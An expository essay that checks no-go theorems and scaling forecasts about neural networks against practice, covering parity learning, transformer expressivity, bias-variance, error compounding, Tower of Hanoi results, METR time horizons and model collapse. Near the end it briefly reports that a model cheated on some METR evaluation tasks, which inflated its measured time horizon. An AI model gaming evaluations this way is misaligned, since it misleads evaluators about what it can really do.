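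The proof reduces a known hard problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to the engineer's task. The problem gives labelled strings of bits, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and asks which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, one could run it on these strings and see whether the resulting program beats guessing. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such method exists.

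Guerzhoy objects that D changes meaning between the main text and the proof. It first stands for the distribution of human situations and behaviours, then for any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The reduction works only with the wider meaning, because the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance need not come from human behaviour. But a method might learn from human behaviour and still fail on those strings. With the wider meaning, the theorem only restates the well-known fact that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn from examples.

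To make the gap obvious, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same proof would then imply that nobody can learn to classify ImageNet, which networks have learned to do. It would also imply that nobody can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that they simplified some parts of the task but may have made another part harder by requiring success on every distribution. This objection seems right, and it is enough to defeat the claim that the theorem covers human-like AI.

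A better proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. One might instead look for some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, a person can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result. But Guerzhoy points out that this failure is not interesting, because the training data leave out the key, and learning is obviously impossible if someone picks the data to defeat it. Any proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, because a method that suits the structure of human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would not. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, and the question remains open in complexity theory.

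### One pass through a fixed number of layers

A theorem can also fail to apply in practice because people use the method differently from the way the proof assumes. A good example is the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Each layer updates all the lists at the same time using attention, which computes how relevant the other tokens are to each token and mixes in information from them accordingly. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so it performs the same number of consecutive steps before producing the next token, whether it has read ten words or ten thousand.

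Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with hard attention, in which each attention unit uses only the highest-scoring position, cannot compute parity or check whether brackets match for long inputs. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits at values that give their positions the highest scores, so the attention units use almost none of the other bits. Repeating this layer by layer leaves an output that depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with input length. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output.

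Hahn's stronger result assumed hard attention, but real transformers use soft attention, which spreads over many positions. Hahn argued that trained models often concentrate on a few positions anyway. He also had a weaker result for soft attention, in which the model's confidence in its answer falls towards that of a coin toss as the input gets longer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed ways around this limit. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes their explicit design for a two-layer soft-attention transformer that computes parity.

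A broader limit still applies with soft attention. Several groups have proved that a transformer answering in one pass can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates that have a fixed number of layers and in which the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Parity belongs to this class, and Minsky and Papert's two-layer parity machine is almost such a circuit. The class probably excludes following five cups through a long series of swaps and deciding whether a driver can get from one address to another in a city of one-way streets.

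The claim needs "probably" because it combines a theorem, that one-pass transformers stay inside TC⁰, with a conjecture, that the one-way-streets problem lies outside it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that mathematicians have not even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem with a fast algorithm.

The theorem also assumes that the number of digits in the model's numbers can grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If the number of digits is fixed, the class shrinks to AC⁰, which has no majority gates and provably excludes parity. So whether a one-pass transformer can compute parity depends on the assumption about precision. Real models have fixed precision and a maximum input length, so neither assumption describes them exactly.

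### Writing the steps down

People rarely use language models in a single pass on hard problems. The model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The text thus serves as memory, and the number of consecutive steps is no longer fixed. This makes parity simple, because the model can go through the bits and write down after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Each step needs only the last note and the next bit.

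In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much chain of thought helps a transformer for an input of n tokens.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory; they found no concrete problem where these steps help |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as following the cups |
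| About n² | The one-way-streets problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that have a fast algorithm |

Their constructions use slightly idealised attention and a small change to a standard component of the transformer, so they do not apply to every commercial model as it stands. Those details do not affect the main point, which is that the one-pass theorem is still true but does not cover models that write out their work.

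The remaining question is whether a model can practically run enough steps. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² steps means generating a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal think higher powers of n are likely to be impractical for a large model. A critic can therefore no longer just say "transformers cannot do this", but has to say how many steps the task needs and how much compute they take.

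### Parity, where the theorem and practice agree

All these results about transformers concern what a network can compute with ideal weights, and they don't show that training will find those weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) makes the same point about Blum and Rivest's theorem, noting that the existence of suitable weights is no reason to expect a training method to find them with a reasonable amount of computation. Gradient descent usually doesn't find suitable weights for parity.

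In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah picked a random secret subset of the d input bits. They trained a network on random d-bit strings, each labelled by whether the number of ones in that subset was odd or even. The network had one hidden layer with 10d units, which is enough to compute any of these parities. Training worked for 5 or 10 bits, but at around 30 bits accuracy never rose above chance in a reasonable time.

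The explanation takes only a few steps. Write h(x) for the right answer to input x, coded as +1 or −1, p(x) for the network's output, and p′(x) for the way that output changes with the weights. For squared error, the gradient is the average over all inputs of

(p(x) − h(x)) · p′(x).

Only the part with h(x) · p′(x) depends on which subset is the secret one. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, like axes at right angles to each other. If one takes a fixed arrow and measures how far it extends along each of many perpendicular axes, the squares of these lengths add up to no more than the square of the arrow's own length. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets and therefore 2ᵈ axes. On average each gets at most a 2ᵈ-th part, which gives

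variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2ᵈ,

where G is a bound on the size of p′ and the variance measures how much the gradient differs from one secret subset to another.

For 30 bits, 2ᵈ is about a billion, so the gradients typically differ by the square root of a billionth, or about 1/33,000, of G. Training estimates the gradient from a sample, and the random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample's size. Reducing the error to the size of that difference would take about a billion examples for each step, and for 60 bits a billion times as many. The bound holds for any architecture and any setting of the weights, so a deeper or wider network does not help.

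Unlike the others, this theorem covers the inputs and the method as used. It applies to random strings, as in the experiment, and to gradient descent, the method people use. It also sets a low standard for success, because the network only has to beat chance by a useful margin, and the network fails to do even that. The experiment fails at about the size where the formula predicts difficulty.

There are loopholes, but they require a different method or unusual networks. Every labelled example gives an equation about which bits belong to the secret subset. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve such equations, needs only about d examples and d³ steps. The problem is easy with this method, though not with gradient descent. They also mention a proof that ordinary training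 with small samples can learn parity, but it relies on specially constructed networks.

The argument averages over all secret subsets, so it shows only that each training method fails on some of them. It also left open whether a particular parity, such as that of all the bits, might be learnable. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) has since closed this gap for networks with one hidden layer, proving that they fail on every fixed parity above a minimal size when trained by gradient descent with a little noise. For transformers, Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, found that slightly changing the weights that compute parity on long inputs makes them compute something else. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, found that the weights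 that compute such functions occupy a vanishingly small region of the possible weights, which a random starting point almost certainly misses.

Gradient descent has a better chance with sparse parities, where the secret subset contains only a small number of bits, k. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, compared with about 10²⁹ ways to choose fifty, so the gradient can carry a usable signal when k is small. Amit Daniely and Eran Malach proved in 2020 that, for certain distributions of inputs, gradient descent can learn sparse parities with a network whose size grows only in proportion to the number of input bits, if k is fixed. *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function* (2025) shows that a transformer can learn them with a number of weights proportional to k alone, provided that training also adjusts the attention.

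Large subsets become learnable when the training data include intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki arranged the secret bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on up to the final answer, so that each intermediate result is the parity of just two earlier values. They proved that if training supplies the correct intermediate results, a simplified one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient step. With 64 input bits and a secret subset of 32, a network trained only on final answers has to distinguish about 1.8 billion billion subsets, while one trained on the intermediate results has to find the right pair for each of them, out of at most 4,371.

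Their experiments with 64 bits agree with this. A transformer trained only on final answers learned nothing, but one given correct intermediate results to build on solved the task. When the transformer had to build on its own intermediate results, it accumulated errors and failed, unless a filter blocked the later steps until the earlier ones had become reliable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found something similar in a task that involved determining whether a set of pictures of sloping lines contained an odd or even number of downward slopes. Training on the final answer alone failed with sets of just three pictures, but training on each picture's slope as well worked quickly.

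*the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, a post on an AI safety research forum, mentions people who know of the impossibility result but believe that some new architecture has solved the problem. Kim and Suzuki's result is easy to misread in that way, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about learning from final answers. Their method succeeds because of the extra labels, and somebody has to know the secret subset to write them. Even the version that builds on its own results needs correct labels for each step during training.

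The parity result also applies to few everyday tasks. In a parity problem, the bits in the secret subset give no hint of the answer unless all of them are known. In most text and images, the parts do give hints. For example, the word "refund" makes it more likely that an email is a complaint. Someone who wants to use the parity result against a technique has to show that the task also gives no hint of the answer until every relevant part of the input is known.

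### How to read a theorem

Before acting on a no-go theorem, it helps to write down three things from its exact statement, not the abstract, and compare each with what people do in practice.

- **Inputs.** Does the theorem cover all inputs, some inputs that may be very rare, or an average over a stated distribution? Check that the symbol for the data has the same meaning in the introduction and in the proof.
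- **Method.** What does the theorem hold fixed? It may be the number of units or layers, a single pass, training by gradients, or the information in the labels. Note which of these an engineer could change, and at what cost.
- **Standard of success.** Does failure mean missing the exact optimum, making a single mistake, or doing no better than chance?

If all three match practice, the theorem is a good reason to stop or to change the method. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't settle whether the approach will work, and the approach may still fail for other reasons.

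*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* proves that finding the exact minimum number of hidden units is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even with a single input. The result covers any method, because if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every case of this problem in polynomial time. But it concerns the worst case and the exact minimum, so it does not rule out making networks smaller in practice. A company that wants to run its model on a phone needs only a network that is small enough and nearly as accurate as the old one, and it can test whether a candidate meets both requirements.

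## Find the quantity that is said to grow, and measure how fast it grows

A no-go claim that extrapolates from a trend depends on how fast some quantity grows, such as the number of examples a system needs or the number of mistakes it makes. Papert warned in 1988 that networks scale badly, but he gave no rate. Other critics have supplied formulas, so we can put numbers into them and compare the results with what happened.

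### Bias and variance

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, argued that neural networks would need impractically many examples to learn hard tasks such as vision. They started from a standard result in statistics. Suppose the right answer for some input is g, and a method trained on a particular data set predicts f. Other data sets of the same size would lead to other predictions. Call the average of all these predictions m. The error then splits into two parts:

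f − g = (f − m) + (m − g)

Now square both sides and average over all possible data sets. The cross term, 2(f − m)(m − g), disappears, because m − g is the same for every data set and f − m averages to zero. This leaves

average of (f − g)² = (m − g)² + average of (f − m)².

The term (m − g)² is the squared bias, the error that would remain even after averaging over many data sets. The other term is the variance, which measures how much the prediction depends on the examples that happened to be in the data set. (This is different from inductive bias, which reduces the variance without adding much error if it suits the task.)

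For example, suppose the right answer is 10. A rigid method predicts 8 whatever the data, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0. A flexible method predicts 7, 10 or 13, depending on which of three equally likely data sets it receives. Its average prediction is 10, so its bias is 0, but its variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The rigid method is always off by 2, but its average squared error is 4, which is lower than the flexible method's 6.

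Geman and colleagues argued that a flexible method can in principle learn any task but needs a huge number of examples to reduce its variance, while a rigid method needs fewer examples but somebody has to build in the right assumptions. Nobody knew what those assumptions were for vision or speech. For tasks such as reading every legible handwritten character, whatever the pen, size or lighting, they wrote that a sufficiently large training set "exists only in theory". Faster computers would not help, because the problem was a shortage of examples.

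They also ran an experiment with 1,200 handwritten digits from twelve people, each digit stored as a 16 by 16 grid of black or white pixels. To make the task harder, they flipped each pixel with a probability of 20%. They trained networks on 200 digits at a time and tested them on 600 others. As they added hidden units, the bias fell and the variance generally rose, though it dipped for the largest networks. They suspected the dip was related to how they trained the networks and when they stopped training. Their lowest error corresponds, on their scale, to misreading roughly two digits in five.

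Every network in this experiment learned from 200 digits, so the results do not show how quickly the error would fall with 2,000 or 200,000. For that, Geman and colleagues pointed to mathematical bounds on the number of examples that would guarantee accuracy. The numbers were prohibitively large, but the researchers acknowledged that this was a kind of worst-case analysis and that there might be room for improvement. Such a bound gives a number of examples that is guaranteed to be enough, so it can't show that a much smaller number is too few.

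### More weights than examples

A related worry was about networks with more weights than training examples. Geman and colleagues compared the problem to fitting a polynomial with more coefficients than data points. Many polynomials pass through all the points, and most of them swing wildly in between. A network with many spare weights might likewise fit its examples perfectly and fail on everything else. Their largest network, with 24 hidden units, had about 6,400 weights for 200 training digits.

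Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples and still do well on new inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that standard image networks could memorise random labels for all 50,000 training photographs, so the networks had more than enough capacity to overfit. Yet the same networks, when trained on the correct labels, classified most new photographs correctly.

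Mikhail Belkin and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, examined how a model's error on new data changes as the model grows. The error first fell and then rose, as the textbooks predicted, peaking at about the size where the model could just fit every training example. Beyond that size the error fell again, often below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent.

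At the peak, roughly one setting of the weights fits all the examples, including their noise, and it is usually extreme. A larger model has many settings that fit, and training can find a less extreme one. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that gradient descent starting at zero ends at the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Nobody has an equally complete explanation for deep networks.

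The bias-variance formula is still true, since it is just algebra. The mistake was assuming that variance must keep rising with the number of weights. Geman and colleagues were right that learning needs a suitable inductive bias. They thought designers would have to build most of it in by hand, but much of it turned out to come from the training method.

### Two bets

In 1995, Larry Jackel, who led a research group at Bell Labs and had communicated the 1992 paper to its journal, made two bets with Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of a rival method, the support vector machine. *The ups and downs of back propagation* (Hinton, 2012) describes the terms. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large networks trained by back-propagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they would not, but he would also win if he found the theory himself. Vapnik then bet that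 by 2005 nobody would be using such networks any more. Jackel lost the first bet and Vapnik lost the second.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop back-propagation, thinks the obstacles it faced in the 1990s were practical. Computers were thousands of times too slow, and labelled data sets were hundreds of times too small. Researchers also started training with weights that were too small, so the error signal faded on its way back through the layers. Hinton had an obvious interest in this explanation, but a result from 2012 supported it. That year, a network from his group, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

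Hinton's account partly agrees with the 1992 paper, because the data sets of the time were too small. The disagreement was about how much larger they had to be. If a few hundred times larger is enough, someone can collect the data. Vapnik could have been right about every network he had seen and still lost his bet, because nobody had measured how performance grew with data over a wide enough range.

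### Methods that only compare nearby examples

The pessimism about data was justified for one family of methods, however. The nearest-neighbour method finds the training examples most similar to a new input and averages their answers. A local kernel method is a smoother version that gives nearby examples more weight, using a bell-shaped function called a Gaussian kernel. Many support vector machines work this way. Hinton explains that they compare the new input with each training case and learn how much weight to give each match, but do not learn what to compare.

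Yoshua Bengio, Olivier Delalleau and Nicolas Le Roux worked out how many examples such methods need in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (2005). The number depends on how often the right answer changes across the space of inputs. They used a theorem that a weighted sum of k Gaussian kernels of equal width can cross any given level at most 2k times along a straight line. If the answer switches between yes and no 100 times along some line, the method therefore needs at least 50 kernels, each centred on its own training example.

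For parity, where flipping any single bit changes the answer, they proved that the number of kernels is at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ for d bits. That is 512 for 10 bits and more than half a billion for 30.

For example, a person who has looked at a few squares of a large chessboard can guess the colours of all the others. A local method can guess a square's colour only from nearby examples, so it needs examples all over the board. Most images vary in many more ways than a chessboard does.

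This forecast has held up. It identifies the quantity that grows, and the growth rate comes from a proof about the method itself. It also shows that a method can escape the limit by applying what it learns in one region to another. Networks with several trained layers can do this. For example, a unit that learns to detect edges from photographs of cats will also detect them in photographs of trucks. Engineers now often run a nearest-neighbour search on the internal representations of a trained network. The comparison is still local, but the network has already done the difficult part by placing inputs with similar meanings close together.

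Geman and colleagues saw no reason to expect trained hidden units to do much better than Gaussian kernels. That seems to be why their forecast was wrong. They took a rate that was roughly right for local methods and applied it to networks, which adapt their features to the data.

### Errors along a chain

A more recent forecast is about language models that write one token at a time, which researchers call autoregressive. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, declares them "doomed". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, reasons that each new token has some probability e of taking the model outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

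P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

This shrinks exponentially with n, and LeCun concludes that the problem is not fixable without a major redesign.

Success falls to one half at the length n where (1 − e)ⁿ = ½, which gives n = ln ½ / ln(1 − e), or about 0.69/e when e is small.

| Accuracy at each step | Steps until success falls to one half |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99% on each try, majority of three independent tries | about 2,300 |
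| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

The majority vote does so well because it fails only if at least two of the three tries are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Three times as many tries therefore make the usable chain more than thirty times as long. Success declines exponentially in every row of the table, but the usable length varies by a factor of a hundred. LeCun's slide gives no value for e, so we can't determine from it whether the models fail after a sentence or after a book.

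Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every step, the errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The 2024 slide leaves out the independence assumption, but LeCun (2025) states it in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called it "a very strong assumption" but still maintained that the drift away from correct answers is exponential.

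Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 99% of tasks and gets every step wrong on the remaining 1%. Its average error rate per step is 1%, as in the first row of the table, but its chance of success is 99% at any length. When errors cluster like this, long chains do better than the formula predicts, but voting does worse, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it on all three tries. Someone who rejects the independence assumption to defend long chains can't rely on it to defend voting.

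The chance of recovering from errors matters even more. Miranda proposes a rival model in which a system that has gone wrong has some chance at each step of getting back on track. If it goes wrong with probability 1% per step and recovers with probability 10%, it will be on track about 91% of the time (10/11), however long the chain. To see which model fits better, Miranda suggests measuring success at different chain lengths in systems whose steps a program can check. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* notes that models that reason in writing can already detect and correct wrong answers they have reached.

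### What happens to the error rate

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the error rate along a chain of steps in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

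The models did worse than a constant error rate would suggest, because they became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the worse the model did on turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so they tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

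This makes LeCun's formula look too optimistic, but the effect disappeared in models trained to reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. In another test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even very large models could add no more than six. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 steps.

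Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to argue optimistically that when a model is already accurate, a small improvement at each step makes the chain it can complete much longer. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a minor gain on an ordinary test, but it multiplies the length by ten, as the table above shows.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The same question was central to a dispute about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves for D disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

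In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with a few more their success rate fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that for the tallest towers the full list of moves would not fit within the models' output limits. His objection is fair for the hardest cases, but it does not explain failures with eight or ten disks.

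Sinha and colleagues think that the models had the correct plan, since they followed it for many moves, but failed to carry it out. The arithmetic shows that this is possible. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per move would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% with eight and almost never with ten. A graph of success against the number of disks would show a sudden collapse, even though accuracy per move stayed the same. The collapse alone is therefore poor evidence that the models couldn't reason, though the arithmetic doesn't prove that they could.

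Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Each call produced one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new positions. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs of confused reasoning.

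Their formula shows why this works. If the model is wrong with a small probability q and only one wrong reply is plausible, that reply wins by a lead of k votes with probability of about qᵏ. With q at one in a thousand and a lead of three, this is about one in a billion, so the chance of even one error over a million moves is about one in a thousand. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times as long does not need many more votes per step.

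Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped very little. Going by Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, this may be because votes are much more useful on single steps than on long answers. At 99% accuracy per step, only about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 steps would be entirely correct, so there would rarely be two correct answers to agree with each other.

The million moves are limited evidence, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, and a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle too. Voting also works only if the right reply is more common than any wrong one at every step. In a trial of 10,000 steps, two runs never failed on the same step, but in the full run shared errors were more common than they would be if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. If the model consistently misunderstood even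 a few steps of a task, more votes would only confirm the wrong answer on those steps.

### How long a task agents can finish

Real work involves planning as well as execution, and people and programs can usually correct their mistakes. METR, which evaluates AI models, tests them on software and research tasks that human experts have also done. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. According to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which discusses the original study, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, and it doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the updated 2026 figures, reports recent growth of about tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow.

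These data allow a rough test of the compounding formula. If a constant error rate were the whole explanation, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of its 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. In February 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 and a half hours for 50% success, but only about one hour for 80%. The model therefore failed on some tasks that take a person an hour, while finishing others that take nearly two working days. Some tasks are much harder for it than others of the same length, and the formula leaves out this kind of clustering.

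The measurements are now nearing the upper limit of what the tasks can measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five take 16 hours or more. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

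LeCun's argument has therefore failed as a forecast that language models would be unable to do long tasks. These models still write one token at a time. If training them to reason in writing, or adding a voting system, counts as the "major redesign" that LeCun's slide allowed for, then the claim rules out very little, because engineers made these changes within a few years while keeping the models autoregressive. The cheating is a serious problem, but it differs from the slow drift into nonsense that LeCun predicted.

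### Errors across generations

Errors might also build up from one model to the next. Language models now produce a growing share of the text on the web, and future models will learn from it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degradation model collapse. Rare content tends to disappear first, because a finite sample often misses it and the next model is then trained without it.

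A simple example shows how the errors add up. Suppose each generation has to estimate only the average height of a population. The first measures a sample of real people, and its squared error is v on average. The next generation never sees these people. It gets an equally large set of artificial heights, scattered around the first estimate, and its own average adds a new random error of the same size. If every generation replaces the old data in this way, the squared error after n generations is

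v + v + v + … + v = n·v,

which grows without limit.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked what happens if nobody throws the old data away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they added each new artificial set to everything that came before. The third generation, for example, learns from the real heights and two artificial sets. Only the newest set brings in new error, and because it is a third of the data, it shifts the average by only a third as much. The squared error grows by a ninth of v. After n generations the total is

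v·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100v if each set replaces the last and about 1.63v if the data accumulate.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the same two sums describe linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships to data. They found the same contrast in experiments with small language models and models that generate images or molecules. Accumulation is also closer to practice, since developers don't delete all human writing whenever they train a new model. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much milder.

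This is good evidence against the claim that training on synthetic data must end in collapse, but the bound only means that the error does not get much worse. With 100 sets of real heights, the squared error would have fallen to v/100, so the artificial sets have added nothing useful. The argument also assumes that the errors are random. Suppose every model makes its artificial heights too tall by the same small amount b. Under replacement, the estimate is 99b too high by the hundredth generation. Under accumulation, the excess is b·(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 4.2b. This is much smaller, but the sum has no upper limit as generations are added, so the bias continues to grow very slowly. Whether real models share such a bias needs to be measured, and the answer may differ between, say, grammar and political opinion.

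### What a usable extrapolation has to state

Anyone who predicts that an approach will fail as it grows should name the quantity that causes the failure, give its measured growth rate, and say what would change that rate. Suppose someone claims that people will never be able to check the code that AI agents write, because the amount of code doubles every year. The relevant quantity is hours of checking, which need not double if automatic tests can handle the routine parts. Estimating its growth requires measurements from projects of several sizes, because a single measurement is consistent with any growth rate. The critic should also explain why the obvious ways to slow the growth, such as better tests or smaller changes to the code, would not be enough. Claims about overseeing more capable models should meet the same standard, and researchers have begun to measure how often such oversight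 succeeds.

An argument that calls growth "exponential" still needs these numbers, because exponential growth can be slow. A quantity that grows by 1% a year grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

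## Ask whether the missing information can come from elsewhere: learning without labels

Critics sometimes object that a method lacks information it needs, so more data of the same kind will not help. Today's language models get most of their abilities from unlabelled text, but for decades people made this objection to unlabelled data. A folder of photographs does not contain the word "cat", for example, and novels contain few notes on grammar. Their arguments were mostly sound, but each assumed something about what the learner had to find out or where the information could come from.

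### Hearing only correct sentences

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that a learner hearing only correct sentences cannot, in general, work out which language they come from. A language here is a set of sentences. The learner has a list of candidate languages, hears sentences from one of them, and guesses which one after each sentence. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on. Every sentence of the language must eventually appear, in any order, and nobody tells the learner that a sentence is wrong.

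Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short proof, which a toy example can illustrate. Language 1 contains the phrases "good" and "very good". Language 2 also contains "very very good", language 3 allows up to three "very"s, and so on. One last language allows any number. An adversary can then defeat every learner:

1. Present phrases from language 1 until the learner guesses language 1.
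2. Add the phrase with two "very"s, and present phrases from language 2 until the learner guesses language 2. Then move on to language 3, and so on.
3. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, stay at that stage forever. The learner has failed on that language.
4. If it always makes the expected guess, it eventually hears every phrase of the unlimited language but keeps going back to guessing a limited one. It has failed on the unlimited language.

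A single correction, such as "nobody says 'very very very good'", would rule out the unlimited language. Gold showed that learners who get such corrections can identify much broader families of languages.

Many cognitive scientists read the theorem as evidence that children are born with knowledge of grammar, since adults rarely correct a child's grammar. Johnson objects that Gold's standard has little to do with children. Gold's learner has unlimited time, but it must get the language exactly right for every possible order of sentences. Children hear ordinary conversation, finish within a few years, and only need to end up with something close to the language around them.

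The result changes if sentences are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, assumed that a grammar produces sentences with fixed probabilities, so the absence of a sentence becomes evidence. If speakers of the unlimited language add each further "very" with probability one half, one phrase in eight has three or more. The probability that a learner hears 100 phrases and none has more than two is then (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 630,000. Horning concluded that random examples are about as powerful as examples with corrections. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* extends the idea to any family of languages that a program can list and recognise, provided that the learner can calculate a minimum probability for each sentence. The remaining obstacle was computation, because Horning's program had to search through so many grammars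 that it could handle only very small ones.

The other assumption, that the learner must identify the language, mattered just as much. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's adversary but required the learner only to produce new strings from the language. Suppose the language contains either all strings of letters or only those of even length. A learner that has seen a thousand even-length strings still can't be sure which it is. But it can keep producing new even-length strings, which are correct either way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any list of infinite languages, even an infinite list, some algorithm eventually produces only new, correct strings.

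The algorithm may end up producing sentences from only a narrow part of the language. Requiring it to cover the full range makes the task impossible again. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) cites a proof that the strongest version of generation "with breadth" is as hard as identification. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give no general limit on how many examples an infinite list requires, so their theorem doesn't explain why language models succeed with the text they have, but it does remove Gold's theorem as a reason to think they must fail.

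### The probability of a sentence

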